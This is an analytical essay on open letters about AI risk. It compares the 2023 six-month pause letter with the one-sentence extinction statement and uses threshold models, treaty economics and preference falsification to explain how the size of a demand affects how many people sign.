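# Size of the ask and breadth of support in AI risk statements

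## The extinction statement and the pause letter of 2023

Since 2023, non-profit organisations have published a series of short statements on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and invited scientists, executives, politicians and ordinary citizens to sign them. In some, the signers agree only that a danger deserves attention, while in others they tell companies or governments to stop doing something. Anyone drafting such a statement must choose between asking for little, in the hope that many different kinds of people will sign, and asking for something definite, at the risk that fewer will.

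Two statements from the spring of 2023 reflect nearly opposite choices between a large ask and broad support. In March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter) called for a halt of at least six months in the training of the most powerful AI models. In May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement), a single sentence about how seriously the world should take the risk of extinction from AI.

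A few terms help in comparing the extinction statement and the pause letter. The *ask* is what a statement requests, and of whom. The *size of the ask* is how much the statement demands. It grows as the request becomes more specific, more immediate and more binding, and as signing becomes more likely to harm the signer. *Breadth of support* is how varied the signers are in employer, profession, politics and country. A statement signed by ten thousand programmers from one city would still have narrow support. A person's *joining threshold* is the number of other signers they must expect before they will sign. A retired professor who risks nothing by signing may have a threshold of zero, while an employee who worries about standing out may have a threshold of several hundred.

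### The demand for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit whose founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several other non-profits. The other signatories first learned of the text when the institute asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the institute released it on Wednesday 29 March; Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, quoting The New York Times, gives the weekday.

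The pause letter's central demand is that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. (Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data.) The letter says the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories cannot arrange a pause quickly.

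Much AI work fell outside the demand. The signers said they were not calling for a "pause on AI development in general", and the Future of Life Institute added in its FAQs that systems already on the market could stay in use and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to work on shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts and meant to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers could meanwhile work on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy.

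Signers of the pause letter endorsed a list of other measures along with the pause, which got most of the headlines. The letter calls for developers and policymakers to work together to create regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks that distinguish real from synthetic material, an auditing and certification system, legal liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption.

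The demand was detailed but vague on some important points. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted on the day of release that the letter did not define the "power" of a model or explain how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later the institute answered part of this in its FAQs. It wrote that most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not name a threshold. It also conceded that the governance measures on its list would take longer than six months.

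### Thirty thousand signatures or fifty thousand

Published accounts of the pause letter give two different totals. The organisers, the Future of Life Institute, claimed "more than 30,000" signers in autumn 2023 in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's leaders, gave the same figure on the letter's first anniversary in *The Pause Letter* (2024). *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signers by two MIT students, put the total at over 50,000 in less than two months. The earlier total is higher by about 20,000, and withdrawn signatures are unlikely to explain the difference.

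Most likely, the larger number counts the signatures people submitted and the smaller one counts those the institute checked and accepted. The institute had good reason to check, because the letter leaked onto social media before its release and pranksters added names to it. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list, and that Aguirre confirmed that both signatures were fake. After the official release, Altman's name reappeared and the rapper Ja Rule's turned up too. In a notice above the list, the institute said it was still collecting signatures but had stopped displaying new ones until its vetting caught up.

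At that moment the page showed a little over 1,100 names, which matches the figure in Kahn's headline. Two days after the letter's release, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) claimed more than 30,000 signers. Far more people had plainly signed than the page displayed. The Future of Life Institute says it checks the signatures it publishes on its open letters through email confirmation, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. The total after these checks is 31,810, which appeared in *FLI Open Letters*, the institute's index of its campaigns, in May 2026 and on the letter's own page in August 2026.

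If this reading is right, some 18,000 submissions, more than a third, failed the checks or never completed them. This is an inference, because neither the institute nor Struckman and Kupiec compared the two totals. The newsletter's figure of "over 30,000", however, came so early that it is very unlikely to have been a vetted count. The same round number may therefore have referred to submissions in March and accepted signatures in September. The safest figures are about 1,100 names displayed at release and 31,810 in the end.

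### The twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released its statement on 30 May 2023, about two months after the pause letter. The full statement is 22 words long. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it ranks this risk with other dangers to whole societies, naming pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

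A short preamble above the sentence gives the organiser's explanation and is not part of what people sign. In it, the center writes that experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement might overcome this obstacle and open up discussion. The statement is also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures share the concern. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. Researchers who privately worry about extinction, and suspect that their colleagues do too, don't have common knowledge of that concern until they have all said so where the others can see.

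Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers at release and described them as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. They included the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists philosophers, legal scholars, economists, climate scientists and nuclear scientists, and notes that the leaders of Meta had not signed. The center confirmed each signer by email or through personal contact. It kept adding names after the release, but the statement's page, unlike the pause letter's, has no running total, so the launch figure of about 350 is the firmest available.

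The signature totals alone don't show which ask was easier to accept, because the two organisations collected names differently. The pause letter asked for more and has 31,810 signatures, about ninety times the extinction statement's 350, but this is poor evidence against the idea that a smaller ask brings in more people. The Future of Life Institute accepted signatures on the letter from anyone with a working email address. The Center for AI Safety presents the statement's signatories as "AI experts and public figures" and sorts them into AI scientists and other notable figures, which leaves no obvious place for the general public. The launch-day figures, 1,100 for the letter and 350 for the statement, come closer to a fair comparison, though the organisers had still recruited in different ways.

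The organisers of both campaigns collected prominent names privately before they went public. Struckman and Kupiec report that the Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry in the weeks before it released the pause letter. According to Roose, the extinction statement went first to a few well-known experts and then to employees of the big laboratories. A person with a high joining threshold who saw either text on its first public day therefore found many names already on it.

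### Four measures of the size of an ask

The two asks differed widely in how specific they were, how soon they would take effect, who had to act on them, and what people might lose by signing.

| Measure | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | One act (stop training), one class of system (above GPT-4), one duration (six months or more) | A risk and two others to rank it with; no act |
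| Immediacy | At once | No date |
| Who must act | All AI laboratories, with governments as the fallback | Nobody in particular |
| Cost to the signer | Severe for the head of a laboratory, moderate for an outsider | Public association with a fear that many had kept private |

A practical test of a request's specificity is whether an observer could later establish that it had been met. The pause letter passes this test despite its loose definitions. A year later, Aguirre could write that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. It would be hard to make a similar judgment about the extinction statement, because a government that gave the problem to a junior minister and one that spent billions on it could both claim to have made it a priority. The mention of pandemics and nuclear war does give the statement some content, since states already devote money, staff and treaties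 to those dangers. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, used the comparison to call for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, but that call was not part of the statement people signed.

The pause letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months. Six months from its date ended on 22 September 2023, and the Future of Life Institute marked the expiry with a fresh call for regulation. A deadline like this makes it obvious when a demand has failed. The words "at least" softened the deadline by setting only a minimum, so someone who thought six months far too short could still sign. The extinction statement has no time limit, so its signers could hold the same position in 2026 as in 2023 without anyone being able to call it overdue.

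The two texts differ most in who is supposed to act. The pause letter calls first on the laboratories and then on governments. Most of its signers belonged to neither group and were asking other people to stop. The extinction statement names no actor. It says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", so a chief executive, a member of Congress and a climate scientist can each agree while assuming that the work falls mainly to someone else. Neither text binds its signers. The only binding measure proposed in either is the moratorium that governments were to impose if the laboratories failed to pause on their own.

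How much a statement demands of a signer depends as much on the signer's position as on the text. For the head of a leading laboratory, signing the pause letter would have meant either halting the company's main line of work or explaining in public why it was continuing. Altman's signature on the letter was forged, and Gorrell noted that his name was so surprising because he appeared to be calling on his own company to stop training its rumoured next model. Two months later, Altman did sign the extinction statement, a single sentence that did not require OpenAI to stop doing anything.

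Signing the extinction statement also put a signer's reputation at risk. Hendrycks told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent signers, had left Google that same month so that he could speak more freely about the technology. Signers took this risk once, on the day the list appeared, and the statement did not require them to change anything about their work.

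Signing the pause letter required less sacrifice from academics and others outside the laboratories than its wording might suggest, because they had no training runs to halt. They did risk criticism, which came quickly. Kahn's report on the day of release included the computer scientist Andrew Ng calling the moratorium "a terrible idea" and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton arguing that the letter fuelled hype and would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. Signers also did not have to agree with the whole text. The institute wrote in its FAQs that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent" and that this was fine.

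Some signers of the pause letter disagreed with much of it. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signers, heard from 37 and spoke to 21 of those in person. Almost none had signed with much hope that a six-month pause would happen, and several doubted that it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer admitted not having read the whole letter. Most wanted to make developers, regulators or the public pay attention. The study is coursework that was not peer reviewed, and its small sample consists of people who chose to reply, so it cannot show how common such views were among the other thirty thousand signers. It does establish that some experts signed a large ask while intending a much smaller one, which is easier when they do not expect anyone to carry out the large one.

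## How a larger ask changes the number who sign

People who receive an open letter usually want to know who else has signed it. An employee of an AI laboratory takes a much greater risk as one of three signers than as one of three hundred, even if the text is the same. The number of signatures therefore depends on how potential signers react to one another as well as on how many agree with the text, so a statement that asks for slightly more may lose almost no support or nearly all of it.

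### The threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled choices between two options where the costs and benefits of each depend on how many other people choose it. His main example is a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, voting, the adoption of new technologies and walking out of a boring lecture. A person's threshold is the number or share of the group that must join before the benefits of joining exceed the costs for that person.

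Thresholds depend on people's circumstances as well as their convictions. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, because they have more to lose if few others strike. Someone who cares only mildly about the cause but risks nothing by joining can have the same threshold as someone who cares a great deal but could lose a job.

Granovetter's central example has 100 people standing in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

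If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals think from what a group does.

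Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by step t. Everyone whose threshold is r(t) or lower will have joined by the next step, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). Joining stops when F(r(t)) = r(t).

Chance can greatly change how many people join. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city whose thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. In 37 per cent of such crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. In another 14 per cent, one person has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. Just over half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although they all come from the same population. If signing works similarly, two letters could draw very different numbers of signatures from equally sympathetic groups, and a low total would be weak evidence that few people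 agreed.

### Raising everyone's threshold

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given and did not ask how the size of a demand would change them. As a hypothetical extension of his example, suppose his 100 people are deciding whether to sign a mild statement, and their thresholds again run from 0 to 99. All of them sign. The organiser then adds a demand that makes signing riskier and raises every threshold by 5. The most willing person now wants to see five other names first, so nobody starts and the total falls from 100 to zero.

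The organiser can still get the larger ask signed by securing five names before the launch. If these come from outside the group, the person with threshold 5 signs, then the person with threshold 6, and so on until all 100 have signed, as before. If they come from within the group, the result depends on which five people they are.

| Thresholds of the 100 people | Names secured beforehand | How many of the 100 sign |
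|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | None | 100 |
| 0 to 99, but with the 1 changed to a 2 | None | 1 |
| 5 to 104 | None | 0 |
| 5 to 104 | Five outsiders | 100 |
| 5 to 104 | The five most reluctant members | 100 |
| 5 to 104 | The five most willing members | 5 |

Recruiting the five most willing people fails because they are the ones who would have signed on seeing five names, and the next person wants ten. If an organiser recruits the five most reluctant people instead, the willing ones can still join in response, and their signatures can draw in others. In practice willing people are easier to persuade, so an organiser who starts with them may have a respectable list at launch and then find that it hardly grows.

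Real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced, but sudden jumps also occur when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people with an average threshold of 25 and varied how widely the thresholds were spread. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the number of rioters grew slowly to about six. Just past that point, the number of rioters jumped to nearly 100.

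The same calculation can illustrate the effect of a larger ask. Suppose the average threshold in a large group is 25 per cent of the group, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Almost everyone ends up signing. If a stronger demand raises the average to 29 per cent, almost everyone still signs, but at 30 per cent only around 4 per cent do. An organiser could therefore add several demands to a draft while losing little support, then lose nearly all of it by adding one more.

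A larger ask need not raise everyone's threshold by the same amount. As the pause letter showed, signing a demand may have few consequences for a professor even when it would have serious ones for the head of a laboratory. A larger ask may even lower some thresholds, because a person who wants companies to stop training large models has more to gain from signing a demand for a pause than a sentence about priorities. The number who sign depends on whether the ask leaves enough people willing to sign first, and enough willing to follow them to keep the list growing.

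### Expected signatures

In Granovetter's model of riots, people react to a crowd they can see, which fits those who come to a letter late and can read the names. People whom an organiser approaches before the launch usually can't see a finished list, so they have to guess how long it will be. In an earlier account of riots by Richard Berk, people decide simultaneously, based on what they expect others to do. Granovetter criticised that account partly because it left out how a riot develops once it has begun, but it fits the early signers of a letter rather well.

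When people decide whether to sign based on how many others they expect to sign, the same group can produce two very different totals. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who found that models of this type may have several stable outcomes. In the group with an average threshold of 30 per cent, the total depends on whether members expect turnout to be above or below a little over 13 per cent. If they expect 10 per cent to sign, only about 9 per cent have thresholds low enough to sign. When members see this shortfall, they lower their expectations, and the total settles at around 4 per cent. If they expect 20 per cent, about 25 per cent are willing to sign, which encourages more people until nearly everyone signs.

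The belief that few people will sign can thus be self-fulfilling. In both cases, the members of this group have the same opinions and the same text, and only their expectations of one another differ. The common knowledge that the Center for AI Safety hoped to create would change those expectations.

Organisers influence these expectations through the signatures they display, and slow vetting can make support look smaller than it is. While the Future of Life Institute was still vetting submissions to the pause letter, the page showed about 1,100 names. Someone who wanted to see 5,000 before signing might have left, even though 5,000 people had already signed.

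### Choosing the size of the ask

An organiser who wants as many signatures as possible will often choose a small ask. But most organisers want signatures to influence someone, and a sentence that asks for nothing may not do that even with a thousand names under it.

As a second illustration, let *a* be the size of the ask, from 0 for an empty statement to 1 for the strongest demand the organiser would consider. Suppose the number of signers falls in a straight line as the ask grows, as 1000(1 − *a*), and the statement's influence is the size of the ask multiplied by the number of signers, or 1000*a*(1 − *a*). An ask of 0.1 gets 900 signers and an influence of 90, and an ask of 0.9 has the same influence with only 100 signers. Influence is highest at 250, when the ask is 0.5 and 500 people sign.

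That answer changes if the audience (say, a government) ignores any statement with fewer than 800 names. An ask of 0.5 then has no influence. The organiser can go no higher than 0.2, which gets exactly 800 signers and an influence of 160. If the audience responds only to the number of names, the best ask is zero.

Audiences may also differ in how much weight they give the content. If influence is proportional to *a* raised to a power *p*, multiplied by the number of signers, the best ask is *p*/(1 + *p*). For an audience that cares strongly about content, with *p* = 2, the best ask is two-thirds, and about 333 people sign. With *p* = 0.5, the best ask is one-third, and about 667 sign. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two competent organisers could choose very different texts because they hoped to influence different people. A legislator deciding whether an issue is respectable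 may count names, while an official drafting a rule may find a few signatures under a precise proposal more useful.

The weakest assumption here is that the number of signers falls in a straight line as the ask grows. In the threshold model, the number can stay almost constant and then collapse. The best ask would then often be slightly smaller than the one that triggers the collapse. Since nobody knows that size exactly beforehand, an organiser has good reason to choose a clearly smaller ask, or to test several drafts in private.

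The calculation also ignores breadth of support because it counts every name equally. The first signer from a rival company or the other political party may add far more to a statement's influence than another programmer from a company that already has 300 names on the list. If a stronger demand drives away only people from well-represented groups, the statement loses less influence than the fall in the total suggests. It may lose much more if the demand drives away everyone from one side of politics.

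### Weaker treaties with more members

The closest formal work on this trade-off is economic research on whether a weak environmental treaty among many countries can achieve more than a strong one among a few. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* (2002) calls the first kind "broad but shallow" and the second "narrow but deep". In the usual models, some countries join and others stay out. Barrett weakened the models' assumption about how rational countries are and considered a treaty that every country had to join, with the level of effort set to give the best collective result under that condition. He found that countries would often do better with this shallower treaty.

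Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, reached a similar conclusion without requiring every country to join. They found that modest targets for cutting pollution could explain why some treaties attract more members and achieve more than the standard theory predicts. *Modesty Pays*, an earlier working paper by Finus (2004), explains the mechanism in detail.

Finus assumed a number of identical countries that decide simultaneously whether to join a treaty and then choose how much to pollute. Each country benefits from its own emissions, at a diminishing rate, and suffers the same harm *d* from every unit that any country emits. No authority can force a country to join, and countries do not pay one another to take part. Country *i*, with emissions *x*ᵢ, receives

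B(*x*ᵢ) − *d*(*x*₁ + … + *x*_N),

where B is the benefit from its own emissions and N is the number of countries.

A country outside an emissions treaty emits until the benefit of one more unit equals *d*, the harm that unit does to that country. In a treaty with *n* members, each member also counts the harm to the other members, so it stops when the benefit equals *dn*. Members' obligations therefore grow as the treaty grows, while outsiders get the cleaner air without taking on those obligations. Finus called a treaty stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. With one standard form of the benefit function, only three countries join, even if there are a hundred.

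Finus represents a weaker target by letting members count only a fraction α of the harm to the group, so they stop cutting emissions at α*dn*. This makes membership less demanding, but it also makes staying outside less attractive, because members clean up less pollution for everyone else. When the target is only moderately weakened, the second effect is stronger and the treaty can hold more members. With α = 0.65, five countries join instead of three. For the two benefit functions Finus worked through in full, total emissions fall and total welfare rises as the target weakens, until participation reaches its maximum. Even then, countries pollute more than they would under the ideal agreement.

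In a laboratory experiment, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, put students in groups of ten. Contributing *q* units to a common pot cost a player *q*² points, and every unit in the pot earned each of the ten players 10 points. A player who considers only their own payoff does best by contributing 5 units. If coalition members must take full account of the benefit to one another, each contributes 5 units times the number of members. The theory predicts that three players will join and contribute 15 units each, while the other seven contribute 5 each, for a total of 80.

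If the rule counts only half of the members' shared benefit, the theory predicts six members, each again contributing 15. The total contribution rises to 110, and the ten players' combined earnings rise from 7,150 points to 9,550. They would earn 25,000 if everyone contributed the ideal 50 units, so the weaker rule achieves only a small part of the possible gain.

The students did not behave as the theory predicted. Dannenberg and colleagues ran ten paid rounds with 100 students under each rule. They also tested a version in which members proposed minimum contributions and the lowest proposal became binding.

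| Rule for members | Predicted number of members | Average number of members | Average contribution of all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the full benefit to members | 3 | 3.50 | 12.1 |
| Count half the benefit to members | 6 | 3.22 | 8.5 |
| Lowest proposal by a member is binding | 3, though other sizes are possible | 5.07 | 14.8 |
| No coalition, voluntary contributions | – | – | 12.3 |

Halving the requirement attracted no more members, and because each member did less, the group ended up worse off than with no coalition at all. More people joined when members had a say in the requirement, but larger coalitions agreed on terms that fell further short of what would have been best for their members. Players were also less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum. In the published version of the study, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public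 Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014) still judged voluntary coalitions less effective than requiring everyone to take part.

The theoretical result also depends on who negotiates. *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements* (Spycher and Winkler, 2022) adds a stage in which the people a government represents choose who will act for them. In one version of the game, strategic choices of delegates cancelled the whole increase in membership that weaker targets would otherwise bring. In another, delegation made it possible to reach the best outcome for the people represented.

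The treaty model applies only in part to open letters. A treaty binds its members to do something burdensome, and each new member increases the temptation to stay out and benefit from the others' work. Most signers of the pause letter were asking somebody else to act, and each new name probably made signing safer for them. A letter's text is also normally fixed before the public sees it, while obligations in the treaty model grow with membership. Finally, a letter achieves something only if its audience responds, whereas a treaty works directly through what its members do.

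Some free-riding happens with letters too, since a researcher who agrees with a text can leave the signing to colleagues and enjoy any benefit without the criticism. But treaty theory applies much better to the head of a laboratory than to a professor. A company that stopped training by itself would lose out while its rivals carried on, and it would gain most if they stopped and it did not. A smaller demand might therefore bring in more companies, for the reasons Finus gave.

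The experiment suggests that sharing a draft with people from several laboratories, professions or parties might increase participation, even if the final demand stayed fairly strong. Most signers of the pause letter were shown a finished text. The risk of sharing a draft is that the least ambitious participant sets the terms, as happened in the experiment. Experiments with treaty-like games can't settle how far this applies to letters.

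### Getting more signatures without asking for less

An organiser can try to make people more willing to sign without weakening a demanding text, for example by recruiting prominent people privately before the launch, as the organisers of both 2023 statements did. Roose reported that Geoffrey Hinton was among the few experts who saw the extinction statement before it reached the big laboratories.

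Hinton was probably among the easier signers to recruit, since he had left Google and had no employer to offend. In the earlier table, adding the most willing members did not help the list grow, but every name there counted equally. Hinton's name presumably mattered far more than an average one to a young researcher unsure whether the concern was respectable.

Granovetter's model can allow for such differences. In his example, a person will join a riot once half of a crowd of 100 is rioting. Only 48 people are, so the person stays out. Now suppose the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and friends count double. The rioters then count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. A few respected colleagues on a list could have the same effect on a potential signer.

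Friends can also hold people back. If only 5 of the 20 friends were rioting, the same 48 rioters would count as 53 out of 120, or 44 per cent. Granovetter's evenly spaced crowd would all riot if everyone counted equally, but in computer simulations where friendships mattered, the most common result was a single rioter. This is a particular problem for breadth of support, because a list that fills up with AI researchers may do little to reassure diplomats or trade unionists, who are waiting to see people like themselves. An organiser who wants varied support may need to recruit a few early signatories from each group, even if one group could supply plenty of signatures on its own.

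When deciding whether to sign a statement, employees may pay special attention to whether their superiors have signed. In July 2026, staff at several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (the pacing statement), which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signature list from 28 July, the day of publication. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic appear near the top. An employee of one of these companies who saw the list could reasonably conclude that signing was unlikely to anger management. However, it is impossible to tell from the order of the names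 who signed first, or whether junior staff were waiting for their bosses to sign.

#### Anonymous signatures

Organisers can also let people sign anonymously. In akrolsmir's copy, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Their entries still listed their employer, so colleagues could see that others at their company had signed. The copy doesn't show how many of them would still have signed if they had been required to give their names.

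Employees have clear reasons to sign anonymously. Current and former staff of AI companies complained in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out. Anonymity does not cancel such an agreement, but it makes retaliation harder and spares the signer public criticism.

One anonymous signature can sometimes make a large difference. In Granovetter's second crowd, nobody was willing to be the second person to join. If anonymity made one of the people with threshold 2 willing to follow a single other person, all 100 would join. This works only if the others count an anonymous participant as they would a named one. They may not, since they cannot check who it is and have to trust the organiser's vetting. An anonymous signature also lacks the prestige that makes a well-known signer valuable. Anonymous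 signing is therefore likely to be most useful where readers care more about how many insiders agree than about who they are.

#### Signatures released together

A third method is to collect signatures in confidence and publish them only once a set number of people have signed, so that nobody has to go first in public. This threshold applies only to publishing the names and doesn't change the demand.

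Treaties often contain a similar device, a minimum participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified it. Finus noted that almost all international environmental agreements had used such clauses and cited theoretical work in which the clauses made treaties more successful. The clause protects a country from bearing the costs of a treaty that hardly anyone else has joined, much as a publication threshold protects a signer from standing out.

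In Granovetter's second crowd, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on, a release number of three would be enough. The first three people could each sign knowing that their name would appear with two others. Once those names were public, the person with threshold 3 would sign, and the rest would follow. A release number would also help the group with an average threshold of 30 per cent, which stalled at a low total when its members expected few others to sign. If the organiser promised to release nothing until 20 per cent had signed, about 25 per cent would be willing to sign.

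Conditional signing would not help the crowd whose thresholds ran from 5 to 104. With a release number of 50, each signer would be sure of 49 companions, but only 45 people have thresholds that low. With a release number of 100, each would be sure of 99, but only 95 people have low enough thresholds. The crowd is always five short, so the organiser needs either five more names from elsewhere or a smaller ask. Conditional signing can overcome people's fear of going first only if enough of them would be content with the list they could form together.

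The release number has to be high enough to reassure cautious people, but if it is too high, the organiser may never reach it and may have to discard hundreds of signatures that would have been useful. Signers also have to trust the organiser to keep an unfinished list secret, and the early leak of the pause letter shows how hard that can be.

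## The case for asking only that the risk be a priority

The Center for AI Safety deliberately left remedies out of its sentence. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the organisers had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message". He also told Matt O'Brien, a reporter at the Associated Press, that the scientists he hoped to bring together could all support a single sentence, even though they might disagree about which dangers were most likely and how to prevent them.

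The more remedies a statement proposes, the fewer people are likely to accept all of them. Suppose a potential signer has a 95 per cent chance of accepting any given remedy, and each judgment is independent of the others. About 77 per cent of people would then accept a list of five remedies, but only 21 per cent would accept a list of 30. A real list would lose fewer people, because someone who wants AI companies audited probably also wants them to be liable for harm. Some people also sign texts they partly reject, as Moshe Vardi did with the pause letter.

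A signature is easier to interpret on a one-sentence statement than on a letter with 30 proposals. Readers of the longer letter can't tell which proposals a signer would defend, or whether a researcher who didn't sign doubts the danger or dislikes one of the proposals.

Hendrycks also wanted to correct a false impression. He told Roose that even people in the field believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many expressed concern in private. That is why he called the statement a "coming-out". He told O'Brien that many of these people had been "silently speaking among each other". He also wrote to the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as reported by Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. A list of names can correct the impression and inform the public without proposing anything.

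### Views that people keep to themselves

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why certain major revolutions took everyone by surprise. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide this while the opposition seems weak. Their silence makes the opposition look weaker than it is, which gives others a reason to stay silent too. Then some minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few more people speak up, and a government that had seemed unshakeable loses its support. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. He argued that East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising by hiding their hostility.

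In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk for the magazine Persuasion, Kuran said we could easily foresee such upheavals if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. He added that people dislike falsifying their preferences, and that the burden of doing so varies from person to person. This helps explain where Granovetter's thresholds come from, because each person weighs the discomfort of staying silent against the likely penalty for speaking.

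David Krueger, the machine learning professor who initiated the extinction statement, described penalties of this kind in AI research. He later told Canadian parliamentarians that extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. He told O'Brien that people used to mock him for his concern. He said scientists also hesitated because they did not want to seem to claim that AI was conscious or "doing something magic". A list of signatories headed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, could make ridicule and career damage less likely.

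It is hard to know how many signers had been hiding their concerns before the statement. Some had recently changed their minds. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter quotes Hinton as saying that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Others had already spoken out, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the pause letter, and Sam Altman, who had warned a Senate subcommittee earlier in May that the technology could "go quite wrong". The idea that signers had hidden their concerns fits less famous researchers best, but the main accounts of those researchers' private fears come from Hendrycks and Krueger, who both promoted the statement.

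Critics also claimed that a silent majority agreed with them. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers, the computer scientist Andrew Ng cited his colleague Chris Manning's view that most AI researchers were quietly building useful software and did not share the fears of a loud minority. If Manning was right, a famous list of worried experts might have made the sceptics even quieter. Researchers' silence alone does not show which side had more hidden support.

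### What a public list adds

People may stay silent even after they learn that others share their view. The political scientist Michael Chwe has argued that public ceremonies and mass advertising help people act together by creating common knowledge, since everyone in the audience can see, or safely assume, that the others are watching too. Private messages often fail to create common knowledge.

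Suppose two researchers in the same department, Ana and Ben, both worry about extinction. Each would raise the subject at a meeting if sure of the other's support. A friend tells Ana in confidence that Ben is worried. Ana still hesitates, because Ben may think he is alone and say nothing. The friend then tells Ben about Ana, also in confidence. Each now knows of the other's concern, but Ana doesn't know that Ben has heard about hers, so she has the same reason to hesitate as before. If both their names appear on a public list, Ana can see that Ben is worried, that he can see she is worried, and that he knows she has seen his name, so both can expect support.

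The preamble to the extinction statement combines Kuran's mechanism with Chwe's, though it mentions neither scholar. The Center for AI Safety hopes to make concern easier to voice, which addresses the cause of preference falsification. It also hopes to create common knowledge that experts take "some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously", which is a looser belief than the one in the sentence they signed.

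A list creates common knowledge only among people who expect one another to have seen it. The center's newsletter reported coverage by the New York Times, CNN, Fox News and the BBC, among others, so a researcher could reasonably assume that colleagues had at least heard of the statement, though they might not have read the names. A commenter on the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* complained that the organisers seemed to have published no new signatures since at least the day before the announcement. The commenter wrote that having Hinton on the list was nice, but that many academics would find it more useful to know who at their own institution had signed.

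### Different reasons for the same sentence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, signed the same sentence as executives who are building it. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, he called it "a tent large enough to include me" because it sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who thinks only a desperate effort can prevent disaster.

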